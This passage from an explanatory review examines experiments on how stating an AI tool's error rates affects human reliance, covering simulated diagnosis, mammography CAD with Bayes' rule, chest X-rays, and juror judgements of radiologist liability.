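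Kim and Song (2020) got a different result in *The effect of message framing and timing*. Their participants chose which items would help them survive in a desert, with suggestions from an AI system. Some read that the system had 80% accuracy, some read that it had a 20% error rate, and some read nothing about its performance. People accepted the AI's suggestions more, and thought them more reasonable, when they had no figure. The 80% and 20% versions had the same effect.

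A 2023 follow-up by the same researchers found the same result for trust. Only about 40 of its 120 participants read each wording, so it could easily have missed anything short of a fairly large effect. It is also unclear why a figure of 80% should put people off. In the speed-dating experiment, people followed the model more when they were given figures of 90% and 95% than when they were given no figure. Perhaps people assume that an AI system is right more than 80% of the time until they learn otherwise.

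Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, described reliability in words instead of numbers. Thirty people in a driving simulator approached a foggy junction in an automated car, which advised them to brake or drive on. Before each drive they read a description such as a "relatively high chance" of success or a "relatively low chance" of failure. The wording had no significant effect on trust or on how often people took the advice.

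That was a weak test, because people could see the junction and check each piece of advice for themselves. People who can do that have little use for a general description of the advice's reliability. When the advice was right in 100%, 75% and 50% of drives, participants took it in 100%, 76% and 52% respectively, and almost every drive ended well.

### An AI that always misread one kind of sample

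Vicente and Matute gave 175 Spanish-speaking university students a task that was also easy to check. The students played clinicians looking for an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome, in pictures of tissue. Each picture mixed dark and light cells, and the students had to decide which colour there was more of. A dark majority meant disease for half the students, and a light majority meant disease for the rest. The mixtures ranged from 80% dark to 80% light. Everyone had to pass a practice round first.

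The students then classified 60 samples, each with the AI's recommendation ("positive" or "negative") above it. The AI was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI. These included five more of the type the AI had misread and five that were exactly half dark and half light, which have no correct answer.

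Before starting, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" and another read that 80% were correct. A third group read only that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors. The true error rate was 16.7%, which Vicente and Matute rounded to simplify the message.

| | "20% wrong" | "80% correct" | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 52 | 59 |
| Errors on the misread type, with the AI | 13% | 20% | 29% |
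| Errors on the misread type, after the AI was off | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| Half-and-half samples classified the AI's way | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| Average estimate of the AI's error rate | 27.3% | 35% | 22.3% |

On the other types of sample, where the AI was right, the three groups did about equally well.

The errors people made after the AI was turned off are more worrying, because they suggest that people had learned the AI's mistake. The same researchers had found this in an earlier paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Students who used a similar AI got 22% of the cases of the misread type wrong, compared with 7% for students who worked alone, and in a second experiment people kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025)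 also found that working with a biased AI made people more biased when judging whether a set of faces was more happy or more sad. People can learn a false rule from mistakes that always fall on the same type of case, but not from scattered ones.

### How much the wording did

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's errors made people less likely to follow its wrong advice and pick up its bias than emphasising its accuracy did, but their comparisons support only part of this conclusion.

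The researchers divided the misread samples into three blocks of five, two with the AI and a final one after it was turned off. The only statistically significant difference between groups was in the second block, where people who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who had read no figure (p = 0.022). In that block, the "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from the group without a figure (p = 0.26) or from the "20% wrong" group (p = 0.997).

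Finding a significant effect with only one of the wordings does not show that the wording matters, because an effect can just reach significance in one group and just miss it in another when the groups hardly differ. Showing that the wording matters requires comparing the two wordings directly. With the AI on, they differ by 7 percentage points, and the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points in favour of "80% correct" to about 19 points in favour of "20% wrong". An experiment would need roughly 300 people per group to detect a 7-point difference reliably.

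The case for "20% wrong" over no figure is stronger than the significance tests suggest. Vicente and Matute applied a strict correction for 36 comparisons at once. An uncorrected comparison of the two groups' errors after the AI was off gives a p-value of about 0.02. The researchers had also registered in advance a prediction that the "20% wrong" group would make fewer errors than the group without a figure. They were less sure about the "80% correct" group but expected its errors to fall between those of the other two, as they did.

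The conclusion is also uncertain for two other reasons. The AI's mistakes were false alarms when a dark majority meant disease and missed cases when a light majority did. People went along with false alarms more often (p = 0.003), and once Vicente and Matute adjusted for this, the differences between the three groups while the AI was on were no longer significant (p = 0.068). The group given no figure may also have done unusually badly. It got 29% of the misread samples wrong, compared with 22% for the AI users in the 2023 study. Compared with that 22%, "80% correct" would have made almost no difference.

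The results fit at least two explanations. The word "wrong" may make people more careful, or any figure may do so, as Kim and Song found, and the difference between the two wordings may be due to chance.

### Knowing the error rate and following the errors

At the end, the students estimated how often the AI was wrong. Those who had read no figure came closest, and their estimates were fairly accurate, but they had also followed the most wrong advice.

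Following the AI's wrong advice may also lead students to estimate a lower error rate for it, because they don't count a wrong recommendation they accepted as a mistake. Students who followed more of the wrong advice also rated the AI as more helpful (a correlation of 0.46).

The "80% correct" group's average of 35% is odd, since these students had read a figure that implied 20%. Their answers also varied much more than the other groups'. Some of them may have answered the wrong way round, giving the share of correct recommendations instead of the share of errors. If about one in seven had entered 80 and the rest had answered like the "20% wrong" group, the average would have been about 35% and the spread nearly as wide as it was. That would be a small practical reason to state the error rate when users need to think about errors.

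### A general warning without a number

Vicente and Matute's second experiment replaced the figure with a general statement. All 198 participants, recruited online, read that AI systems can help reduce human error. Half also read that such systems are "not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. This time the AI misclassified all the samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones.

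A third experiment, with 243 people, repeated this and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows the errors on the misread type, with the second experiment's figures averaged over its two versions of the colour rule.

| | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, warned | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment, not warned | 30% | 28% |
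| Third experiment, warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment, not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning reduced errors (p = 0.005 over the whole task). In the third, it made hardly any difference while the AI was on. People who had been warned made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone.

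Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still stopped people in the third experiment from picking up the bias. Once the AI was off, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, whereas warned people did not. As before, this argument relies on comparing each group with people who had never used the AI, and the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people was again not significant. The warned group also still got 15% of these samples wrong, against 6% for people who had never seen the AI, a difference that would be significant if it were the only one tested.

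The warning's effect is clearer when the two experiments are combined. Weighted by precision, they suggest that it reduced errors on the misread type by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on (95% interval roughly 1 to 16) and by about 12 points afterwards (roughly 5 to 18). This is decent evidence that a warning in words can reduce the bias people pick up, and stronger than the evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

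It is harder to say why the warning did so little in the third experiment while the AI was on. More than 80% of AI users in both groups said they had noticed some of its mistakes. But the AI's label appeared together with the sample, so it may have influenced people before they had formed their own judgement. Vicente and Matute cite a similar finding from Vered and colleagues, whose participants read about an AI system's limitations and still followed its wrong advice.

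Neither the figures nor the warning significantly changed how people classified the half-and-half samples. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI leaned towards its mistaken answer on these samples more than people who had not.

### The missing comparison

None of the three experiments gave one group the number and another the general warning. Comparing the reductions in errors across experiments doesn't show which is better, because the first experiment used students and a different type of misread, while the other two used older people recruited online. The messages also differed in scope. "20% wrong" is about this particular AI, whereas the general warning is about AI systems as a whole, so a user may well think it applies to some other product.

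A fair test would assign people at random to four messages about the same AI:

| Message | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The AI offers recommendations | Nothing, for comparison |
| Some of this AI's recommendations are wrong | A warning about this AI |
| 20% of this AI's recommendations are wrong | The number |
| 80% of this AI's recommendations are correct | The same number, turned round |

Comparing the second and third groups would show what the number adds to a warning, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of the wording. The AI should actually be wrong 20% of the time. The bail researchers came close to such a test when they added information about low accuracy to the court-ordered warnings. The addition made essentially no difference, but they did not try the figure in place of the warning.

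The test would also need a second version in which the AI is better than its users. In Vicente and Matute's task, people working alone made about 2 mistakes in 60, while the AI made 10. Someone who ignored the AI would have done very well, so any message that discouraged people from following it was likely to look successful. With harder samples, the same message could backfire, as the strong graphical warnings did in the bail experiments. Vicente and Matute recognise this danger, citing a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model.

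With two versions, four messages and 300 people in each group, the test would need 2,400 participants, not many more than the 1,994 in the first speed-dating experiment.

### What one error rate hides

The AI was always right on five of the six sample types and always wrong on the sixth. Even a perfectly worded "20% wrong" would therefore have misdescribed it, because its chance of being wrong was not 20% on any sample.

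The third experiment shows what this did to people's decisions while the AI was on.

| Sample (dark/light cells) | AI's errors | People without the AI | Warned AI users | Unwarned AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 100% | 4% | 32% | 35% |
| 40/60 | 0% | 13% | 5% | 3% |
| The other four types | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Average mistakes in 60 samples | 10 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

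The AI appears to have helped people with the 40/60 samples, which they found surprisingly hard on their own, but it did much more harm on the 60/40 samples. An overall error rate averages the two, so it gives users reason to be equally suspicious of both, and also of the four easy types, where there are no errors to find.

Separate figures for positive and negative recommendations would have been more useful. Half of the 60 samples show disease. If the AI's mistakes are all false alarms, it calls 40 samples positive, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 negative, all correctly.

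| | Mistakes are false alarms | Mistakes are missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Positive recommendations that are wrong | 10 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Negative recommendations that are wrong | 0 of 20 | 10 of 40 |

The overall accuracy is the same in both columns, but the false discovery and false omission rates show which of the AI's answers to check. If all its errors are false alarms, a user can accept every negative and check only the positives. A plain description of when the AI fails would narrow the search further. Users told that "This AI is unreliable when the two colours are nearly balanced" could check just 20 samples, half of which the AI gets wrong, and accept its answers on the other 40, which are always right. No experiment here tested such a message.

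The overall figure also depends on how common the difficult type is. That type made up one in six samples in this task, so the AI was wrong one time in six. In a clinic where half the samples were of that type, the same AI would be wrong half the time.

In real medicine, the difficult type may be a group of patients. Vicente and Matute (2023) explain that an AI system tends to do badly on groups that are scarce in its training data. Those groups are usually scarce in the test data too, so the system can misdiagnose most of these patients and still have a high overall accuracy. A doctor who mainly treats them would then see far more mistakes than the stated figure implies. To warn her, the developer has to test the system on enough of these patients to report a separate accuracy figure for them.

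## Radiologists who are given a tool's hit and false alarm rates

By 2016, more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that looks for possible cancers on a scan, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022). Even if a radiologist has a CAD system's hit and false alarm rates, and they are right for her patients, she must still combine them with the base rate to work out the chance that a flagged woman has cancer.

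### From error rates to the chance of cancer

Suppose 0.5% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the tool flags 95% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. Branch and colleagues used these rates, among others, in their experiments. With these rates, 0.475% of the women screened have cancer and are flagged (0.5% × 95%), and 4.975% do not have it but are flagged (99.5% × 5%). In total, 5.45% are flagged, so a woman with a flagged mammogram has an 8.7% chance of having cancer (0.475 / 5.45).

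This calculation is Bayes' rule. If the base rate is *p*, the hit rate *h* and the false alarm rate *f*, the chance of cancer after a flag is *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. After a clearance it is *p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)], which here is about 1 in 3,800. (The formula that Branch and colleagues print for clearances has the wrong denominator.)

The calculation is easier with counts of patients.

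| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 995 | 1,090 |
| Cleared | 5 | 18,905 | 18,910 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Of the 1,090 flagged women, 95 have cancer, which is again 8.7%. The false alarms outnumber the hits because 5% of the many women without cancer is more people than 95% of the few who have it.

A common wrong answer is 95%. Someone may reach it by confusing the hit rate with the chance of cancer after a flag, which psychologists call the inverse fallacy. They may also reach it by ignoring how rare cancer is and treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand, which is base-rate neglect. Because both mistakes give 95%, the answer alone doesn't show which one they made.

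The table below gives the correct chance of cancer after a flag for all the base rates and false alarm rates in the experiments, with a hit rate of 95%.

| False alarm rate | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 0.5% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Base rate 5% | 50% | 17% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 5% |

In the last column, the tool flags 95% of women with cancer and 95% of women without it, so a flagged woman's chance of having cancer is still the base rate.

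### Estimates 30 points too high

Branch and colleagues recruited 28 practising radiologists at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. Only three specialised in mammography, and some were still trainees. On each of 20 screens, the radiologists saw the base rate, the hit rate (95% or 100%), the false alarm rate and the tool's result for a mammogram, but not the mammogram itself. They then moved a slider to estimate how likely the woman was to have cancer. In a second experiment, 25 people with no special training did the same task.

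| | Radiologists | Non-professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 560 | 2,000 |
| Average overestimate | 30 points | 37 points |
| Spread of the errors (standard deviation) | 31 points | 27 points |
| Average time per estimate | 40 seconds | 28 seconds |

The correct answers average about 5%, so the radiologists' estimates must have averaged about 35% and the non-professionals' about 42%. The radiologists were significantly closer, but both groups' estimates were far too high.

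It is less clear that people particularly tend to overestimate the chance of cancer. For either hit rate, 19 of the 20 correct answers are below 20%, so almost any mistake or guess will be too high. Someone who left the slider in the middle every time would overestimate by about 45 points.

The non-professionals' estimates varied significantly with the base rate, but the radiologists' did not. Branch and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that untrained people took better account of the base rate. However, the non-professionals gave nearly four times as many estimates, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

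The non-professionals also decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. They recalled 83% of the women the tool had flagged and 38% of those it had cleared, and their decisions broadly followed their estimates of the risk. A high recall rate can be justified. If a woman's chance of cancer is 8.7%, recalling her is the better choice as long as missing a cancer is worse than about ten needless recalls. A radiologist who thinks her chance is 40% will also recall her, but because of a wrong estimate.

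If a tool with a 100% hit rate clears a mammogram, the woman can't have cancer, yet participants often recalled these women. Branch and colleagues take this as evidence that at least some recalls were unreasonable. But participants may not have believed that a tool could catch every cancer, and that doubt would be justified in a real clinic.

Everyone in these experiments saw the error rates, so the results don't show whether seeing them helps. They do show that doctors can't be relied on to turn the two rates into the probability they need. The radiologists didn't make recall decisions, and a mammogram would have given them much better evidence than the tool's verdict.

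### Which numbers had too little influence

Branch and Hegdé (2023), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, repeated the task with 13 new non-professionals and a hit rate fixed at 100%. The average overestimate was 33 points, and it did not change when the same numbers described a breathalyser test for drunk drivers or a drone search for snipers, so fear of cancer is not the main cause.

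Branch and Hegdé then estimated how much each piece of information contributed to the differences between people's answers. Together, the pieces of information explained about 46% of the variation in the cancer task. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of their contributions differed significantly from an equal share. Branch and Hegdé conclude that the errors can't be blamed on any single cause, including base-rate neglect.

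Equal shares are an odd standard, because Bayes' rule does not give the inputs equal influence. The right-hand column below shows what the same breakdown would be for someone who answered every question correctly.

| Input | Participants' answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's verdict | 48% | 26% |
| False alarm rate | 19% | 18% |
| False alarm rate in combination with the verdict | 31% | 18% |
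| Base rate, alone and in combination with the other inputs | 3% | 38% |

By this standard, the base rate had far too little influence and the tool's result had too much. But Branch and Hegdé are right that base-rate neglect can't explain all the errors. When a tool with a 100% hit rate finds no cancer on a mammogram, the chance of cancer is zero at any base rate, yet the radiologists in the first study still overestimated it.

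Both papers also report what they describe as a new effect, that people take the false alarm rate into account after a flag but ignore it after a clearance. Ignoring it after a clearance is hardly an error. With a 100% hit rate, the false alarm rate doesn't change a cleared woman's chance of cancer. With a 95% hit rate, it makes very little difference, since her chance of cancer is about 1% or less unless the false alarm rate is 95%.

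### Advice from a tool that overdiagnoses a rare disease

A tool's predictions can fail to match the base rate if its developers trained it on data in which a rare disease was common. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, published in November 2025, tested how people respond to such a tool. Its 46 participants, all lay people in the UK, diagnosed 120 invented patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They answered before and after seeing an AI model's advice.

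For half the patients, the advice came from a model trained on equal numbers of the three diseases, and for the other half from a model trained on about 90% dengue cases. Participants read that colds are the "most prevalent human disease" and that dengue is "very rare", with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. They saw no accuracy figures. The researchers picked the patients so that each model was right exactly half the time.

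| | Balanced model | Mostly dengue model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

People largely stopped following the second, biased model's advice, even when it was right, but they still picked up some of its bias. Advice from the balanced model reduced the odds of their choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the biased model raised them by more than half. People who used the biased model also chose dengue more often over time in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the advice for that patient. The students in the simulated diagnosis task learned an AI's mistake in much the same way.

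Before the advice, people made about 63 dengue diagnoses for every 100 diagnoses of a cold, which is very many for a disease with six local cases on the continent. The symptoms fitted all three diseases, so they gave little reason to choose the rarest. The study nevertheless finds little sign of base-rate neglect for dengue, because people chose it less often than a cold.

The reliance results are hard to interpret because the patients did not match the base rates that participants had read. The three diseases were about equally common among the balanced model's patients, and dengue was even more common among the other model's patients. Participants had read that dengue was rare, so anyone who took this seriously would have rejected much correct advice, and the researchers would have counted this as under-reliance. The figure of 0.12 may be low partly because people used the base rate sensibly.

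### Counting patients as a remedy

The best-known remedy for base-rate neglect is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines as counts that preserve the base rate. The mammogram example would then read: "Of 20,000 women, 100 have cancer. The tool flags 95 of these 100, and 995 of the other 19,900." The reader only has to compare 95 with 995, because both counts already reflect the base rate.

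The best estimate of how much natural frequencies help people solve Bayesian reasoning problems comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that 4% of people in the meta-analysis solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. An early version, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), covered 90 comparisons from 30 papers and found a smaller advantage when both formats came with a visual aid. Medical students gain more than most people. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, their share of correct answers over four problems rose from 7% with probabilities to 45% with natural frequencies.

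That is a large improvement, but most people still get the wrong answer. Weber and colleagues found that many of these people convert the counts back into probabilities and then get lost in the calculation. A review of the field, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), puts typical accuracy with frequencies at 20% to 50%. According to the review, training and visual aids also help people who work with probabilities.

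Radiologists can also work with odds. Before the mammogram, the odds of cancer in the example are 1 to 199. A flag multiplies these odds by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 95/5 or 19, which gives 19 to 199, the same 8.7% probability. The arithmetic is short, but *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a trial with 329 medical and psychology students in which only 21.6% got the right answer this way, compared with 36.2% with natural frequencies.

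Medical training does not remove the need for a better format. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, often with some confidence. On a score that combined correctness and confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The 19 specialists and senior physicians did better than the 11 residents, but these groups are small.

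There is little evidence on natural frequencies with AI tools. Branch and colleagues showed every rate as both a fraction and a frequency, such as 0.005 and "5 in 1000", and people still overestimated badly. These were not natural frequencies, though, because each rate was converted separately. A reader who sees "5 in 1000" for the base rate and "50 in 1000" for the false alarm rate has to realise that the second thousand contains only healthy women, and then do the same calculation as before.

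Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, came closer to testing the format on an AI tool. They asked 153 people on machine-learning courses about two image classifiers that never missed their target but had a 5% false alarm rate, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The chance that a flagged image showed the target was therefore about 2%. Half chose this answer when the question used percentages, and 58% when it used frequencies, but the gain was not statistically significant in any of the three groups they analysed. The frequency question also took its numbers from separate groups ("5 out of 100 healthy bushes" and "1 out of 1,000 bushes"), so it wasn't a full test of natural frequencies either. Of an earlier group of 98 learners who saw only the percentage version, 39% were right.

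In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) had lay people judge whether photographs showed skin cancer, with help from an AI system that gave its confidence in each case and was right on 12 of 15 photographs. Confidence scores that matched the system's real accuracy helped people adjust their reliance on it when shown as frequencies, but not when shown as probabilities. The users did not have to do a Bayesian calculation, though, because a well-calibrated confidence score already takes the base rate into account.

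None of these experiments gave people an AI tool's error rates in true natural frequencies and then checked whether they made better decisions. Doing the calculation for them might be simpler. Branch and colleagues suggest that CAD systems could display the expected probability of cancer for each mammogram. The developer would have to adjust that probability to each clinic's base rate.

### Wrong answers on chest X-rays

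Radiologists may go along with an AI tool's wrong answer even when they can see the image themselves. In a pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. They had no help the first time, but in the other three sessions they saw results from what they believed were different AI programs. The researchers had written the results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, with four missed cancers and eight false alarms.

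The table shows the radiologists' errors on those 12 X-rays. The analysis excludes one radiologist who had seen through the cover story.

| | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

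The radiologists spotted nearly all four cancers on their own, but missed between a fifth and a third of them after the AI labelled the X-rays normal. With five radiologists and four X-rays, each percentage in the first column is based on only 20 readings, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Its direction is less uncertain, because all three increases in missed cancers were statistically significant. On the 78 X-rays where the AI was right, using it made the radiologists more accurate.

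Before every session with AI, the radiologists in the pilot heard that the program had an AUC above 0.85, which was true of the invented results. Bernstein and colleagues presume that radiologists are more easily misled by a system they think is more accurate, but the pilot could not test this or any other effect of the figure, because every radiologist heard the same one.

The radiologists could not have worked out from an AUC how far to trust a "normal" result. Half of the patients had lung cancer, and 4 of the AI's 41 "normal" results were wrong, or about one in ten. If only 0.5% of patients had cancer and the error rates were the same, about 1 in 1,800 "normal" results would be wrong. The radiologists knew that the sample contained more cancer than usual, but the researchers did not tell them how much more.

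## Jurors who are told an AI system's error rates

When a radiologist overlooks a cancer, the patient may sue, and a jury has to decide whether the radiologist took enough care. If an AI system also examined the scan, its error rates may come up in court. Jurors already know that the patient had cancer, so they know whether the AI was right. But they have to judge how seriously a careful radiologist would have taken the AI's result without knowing that.

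### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray pilot, worked with Grayson Baird and other colleagues to test how error rates affect this judgement, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They had 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and another 682 read about one sued for missing lung cancer in a patient who later died. Xi and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States. Each answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

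Each case had five versions. In one there was no AI. In two the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it had found it. One version of each pair gave an error rate: a false omission rate of 1% for the AI that missed the abnormality, or a false discovery rate of 50% for the AI that found it. The results below come from a news report, AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

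| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% false discovery rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, an AI that had also missed the bleed did not significantly help or hurt the radiologist (p = 0.33 compared with no AI), while an AI that had found it hurt her (p = 0.01). Telling jurors either error rate helped her. With about 130 people per version, chance would rarely produce drops of 16 and 24 points.

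Without error rates, the results in the cancer case were similar. An AI that also missed the cancer made no clear difference (p = 0.77), and one that found it counted against the radiologist. Giving the error rates lowered support for the patient by only 7 and 6 points, and chance could easily produce either drop in groups of this size (p is roughly 0.2 to 0.3). Bernstein and his co-authors suggest that the effect differed between the cases because people saw the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

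A jury decides together, so shifts in individual opinion can have a large effect on verdicts. If twelve jurors were drawn at random from the group who read that the AI had found the bleed, a majority would initially side with the patient about 92% of the time. If they were drawn from the group who also read the false discovery rate, the figure would be about 36%. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and much more about the case, which would probably weaken the effect of any one number.

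### A coin toss that raises the odds 49-fold

A flag from an AI with a 50% false discovery rate can be strong evidence of a bleed, even though half the scans it flags show none. Suppose 2% of all scans show a bleed. A flag then raises the chance of a bleed from 2% to 50%, and the odds rise by a factor of 49, from 1 to 49 before the flag to 1 to 1 after it. A radiologist who sees such a flag should look at the scan very carefully. A juror who hears the 50% figure may instead think the flag is no more informative than a coin toss and conclude that the radiologist was free to ignore the AI.

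Learning the figure could still reasonably make jurors more lenient towards the radiologist. If they had assumed that the AI's flags were nearly always right, they would have thought she had ignored a stronger warning than she had. But in the bleed case, the figure seems to have removed the flag's effect entirely, since people who knew the false discovery rate sided with the patient no more often than people who had read nothing about an AI. The flag still meant that a bleed was as likely as not, and ignoring that should surely count for something. In the cancer case, more of the flag's effect may have remained, since 73.1% sided with the patient, compared with 65.2% without AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

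The 1% false omission rate is harder to interpret. It means that only one in 100 cleared scans has a bleed, which makes it more understandable that a radiologist would feel reassured by a clearance. Jurors may also infer that the bleed was very hard to see if such a reliable AI missed it, but that inference depends on the share of all bleeds that the AI misses, which is a different number. The table shows what that share would be for a single tool with both of the experiment's error rates, in two hospitals that each scan 10,000 people.

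| | 2% of scans show a bleed | 10% of scans show a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI flags | 204 | 1,837 |
| Bleeds it finds | 102 of 200 | 918 of 1,000 |
| Bleeds it misses | 98 of 200 (49%) | 82 of 1,000 (8%) |
| A flag multiplies the odds of a bleed by | 49 | 9 |
| A clearance lowers the chance of a bleed | from 2% to 1% | from 10% to 1% |

The AI misses about half of all bleeds in the first hospital, so jurors can infer almost nothing from this miss about how hard the bleed was to see. In the second hospital it misses only one in twelve, so a miss is some evidence that the bleed was unusual. Jurors who know only the 1% figure can't tell which situation they are in. They may also think the AI misses 1% of bleeds. Even Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) loosely defines the rate as a share of "AI results", although it is a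 share of negative results only.

Neither rate shows how carefully the radiologist looked, or whether most radiologists would have seen the bleed. A more direct test would be to mix the scan with others and show them to radiologists who don't know what happened to the patient. If nearly all of them see the bleed, the AI's false discovery rate is a poor excuse for missing it. The test would also need to include the AI's result, because in the chest X-ray pilot a wrong "normal" result from the AI made radiologists miss cancers they had nearly always spotted on their own.

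The error rates made people more lenient towards the radiologist, at least in the bleed case. The experiment can't show whether the rates improved anyone's judgement, because the invented cases have no correct verdict.

### The number, or the mention of mistakes

Bernstein and his co-authors think the error rates reminded people that AI is imperfect and so made them more forgiving of the radiologist's mistake. Bernstein told Brown University that people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

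This would explain why both figures helped the radiologist, although 1% makes the AI look very good and 50% makes it look bad. It fits less well with the results for people who read that the AI had also missed the bleed. They already knew it made mistakes, yet the 1% figure still made them more lenient. They may have reasoned that the bleed was hard to see.

The experiment tested only one value of each error rate, so it can't show whether people responded to the number or just to the mention of mistakes. A follow-up could tell some people that the AI had found the bleed and that only 5% of its flags were false. If any mention of error helps the radiologist, this should too, but if people weigh the number, it should help her much less or even hurt her. Another group could read that the AI sometimes raises false alarms, without a number.

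### Reading the scan twice

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

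In the first version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the second, she read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. Among those who read the first version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) for the second (p = 0.0002). This 22-point drop is about as large as the drop from disclosing the 50% false discovery rate in the earlier bleed case.

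Some leniency makes sense because reading the scan twice is evidence of effort, but the radiologist who did so also missed the bleed twice, the second time after a warning. The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether she formed her own opinion first, so either could have caused the effect. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says the study did not explore the reasons. A news report by AJMC (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the bleed too.

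Reading every scan twice takes time, as Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). Agreeing with the AI is a quicker way to avoid blame. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with it, and that patients then suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 32% were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 31% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess themselves. If radiologists expected juries to learn how often the AI's flags are false, they might feel safer overruling them. That would spare some patients needless tests, but radiologists would also miss more bleeds if they couldn't tell which flags were false.

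Doctors outside radiology may also have an incentive to agree with the AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment on treatment decisions with 2,000 American adults, found that people judged doctors who had accepted the AI's advice less liable. But in some legal systems, court-appointed experts determine liability instead of lay jurors, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

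### What error rates do to fingerprint evidence

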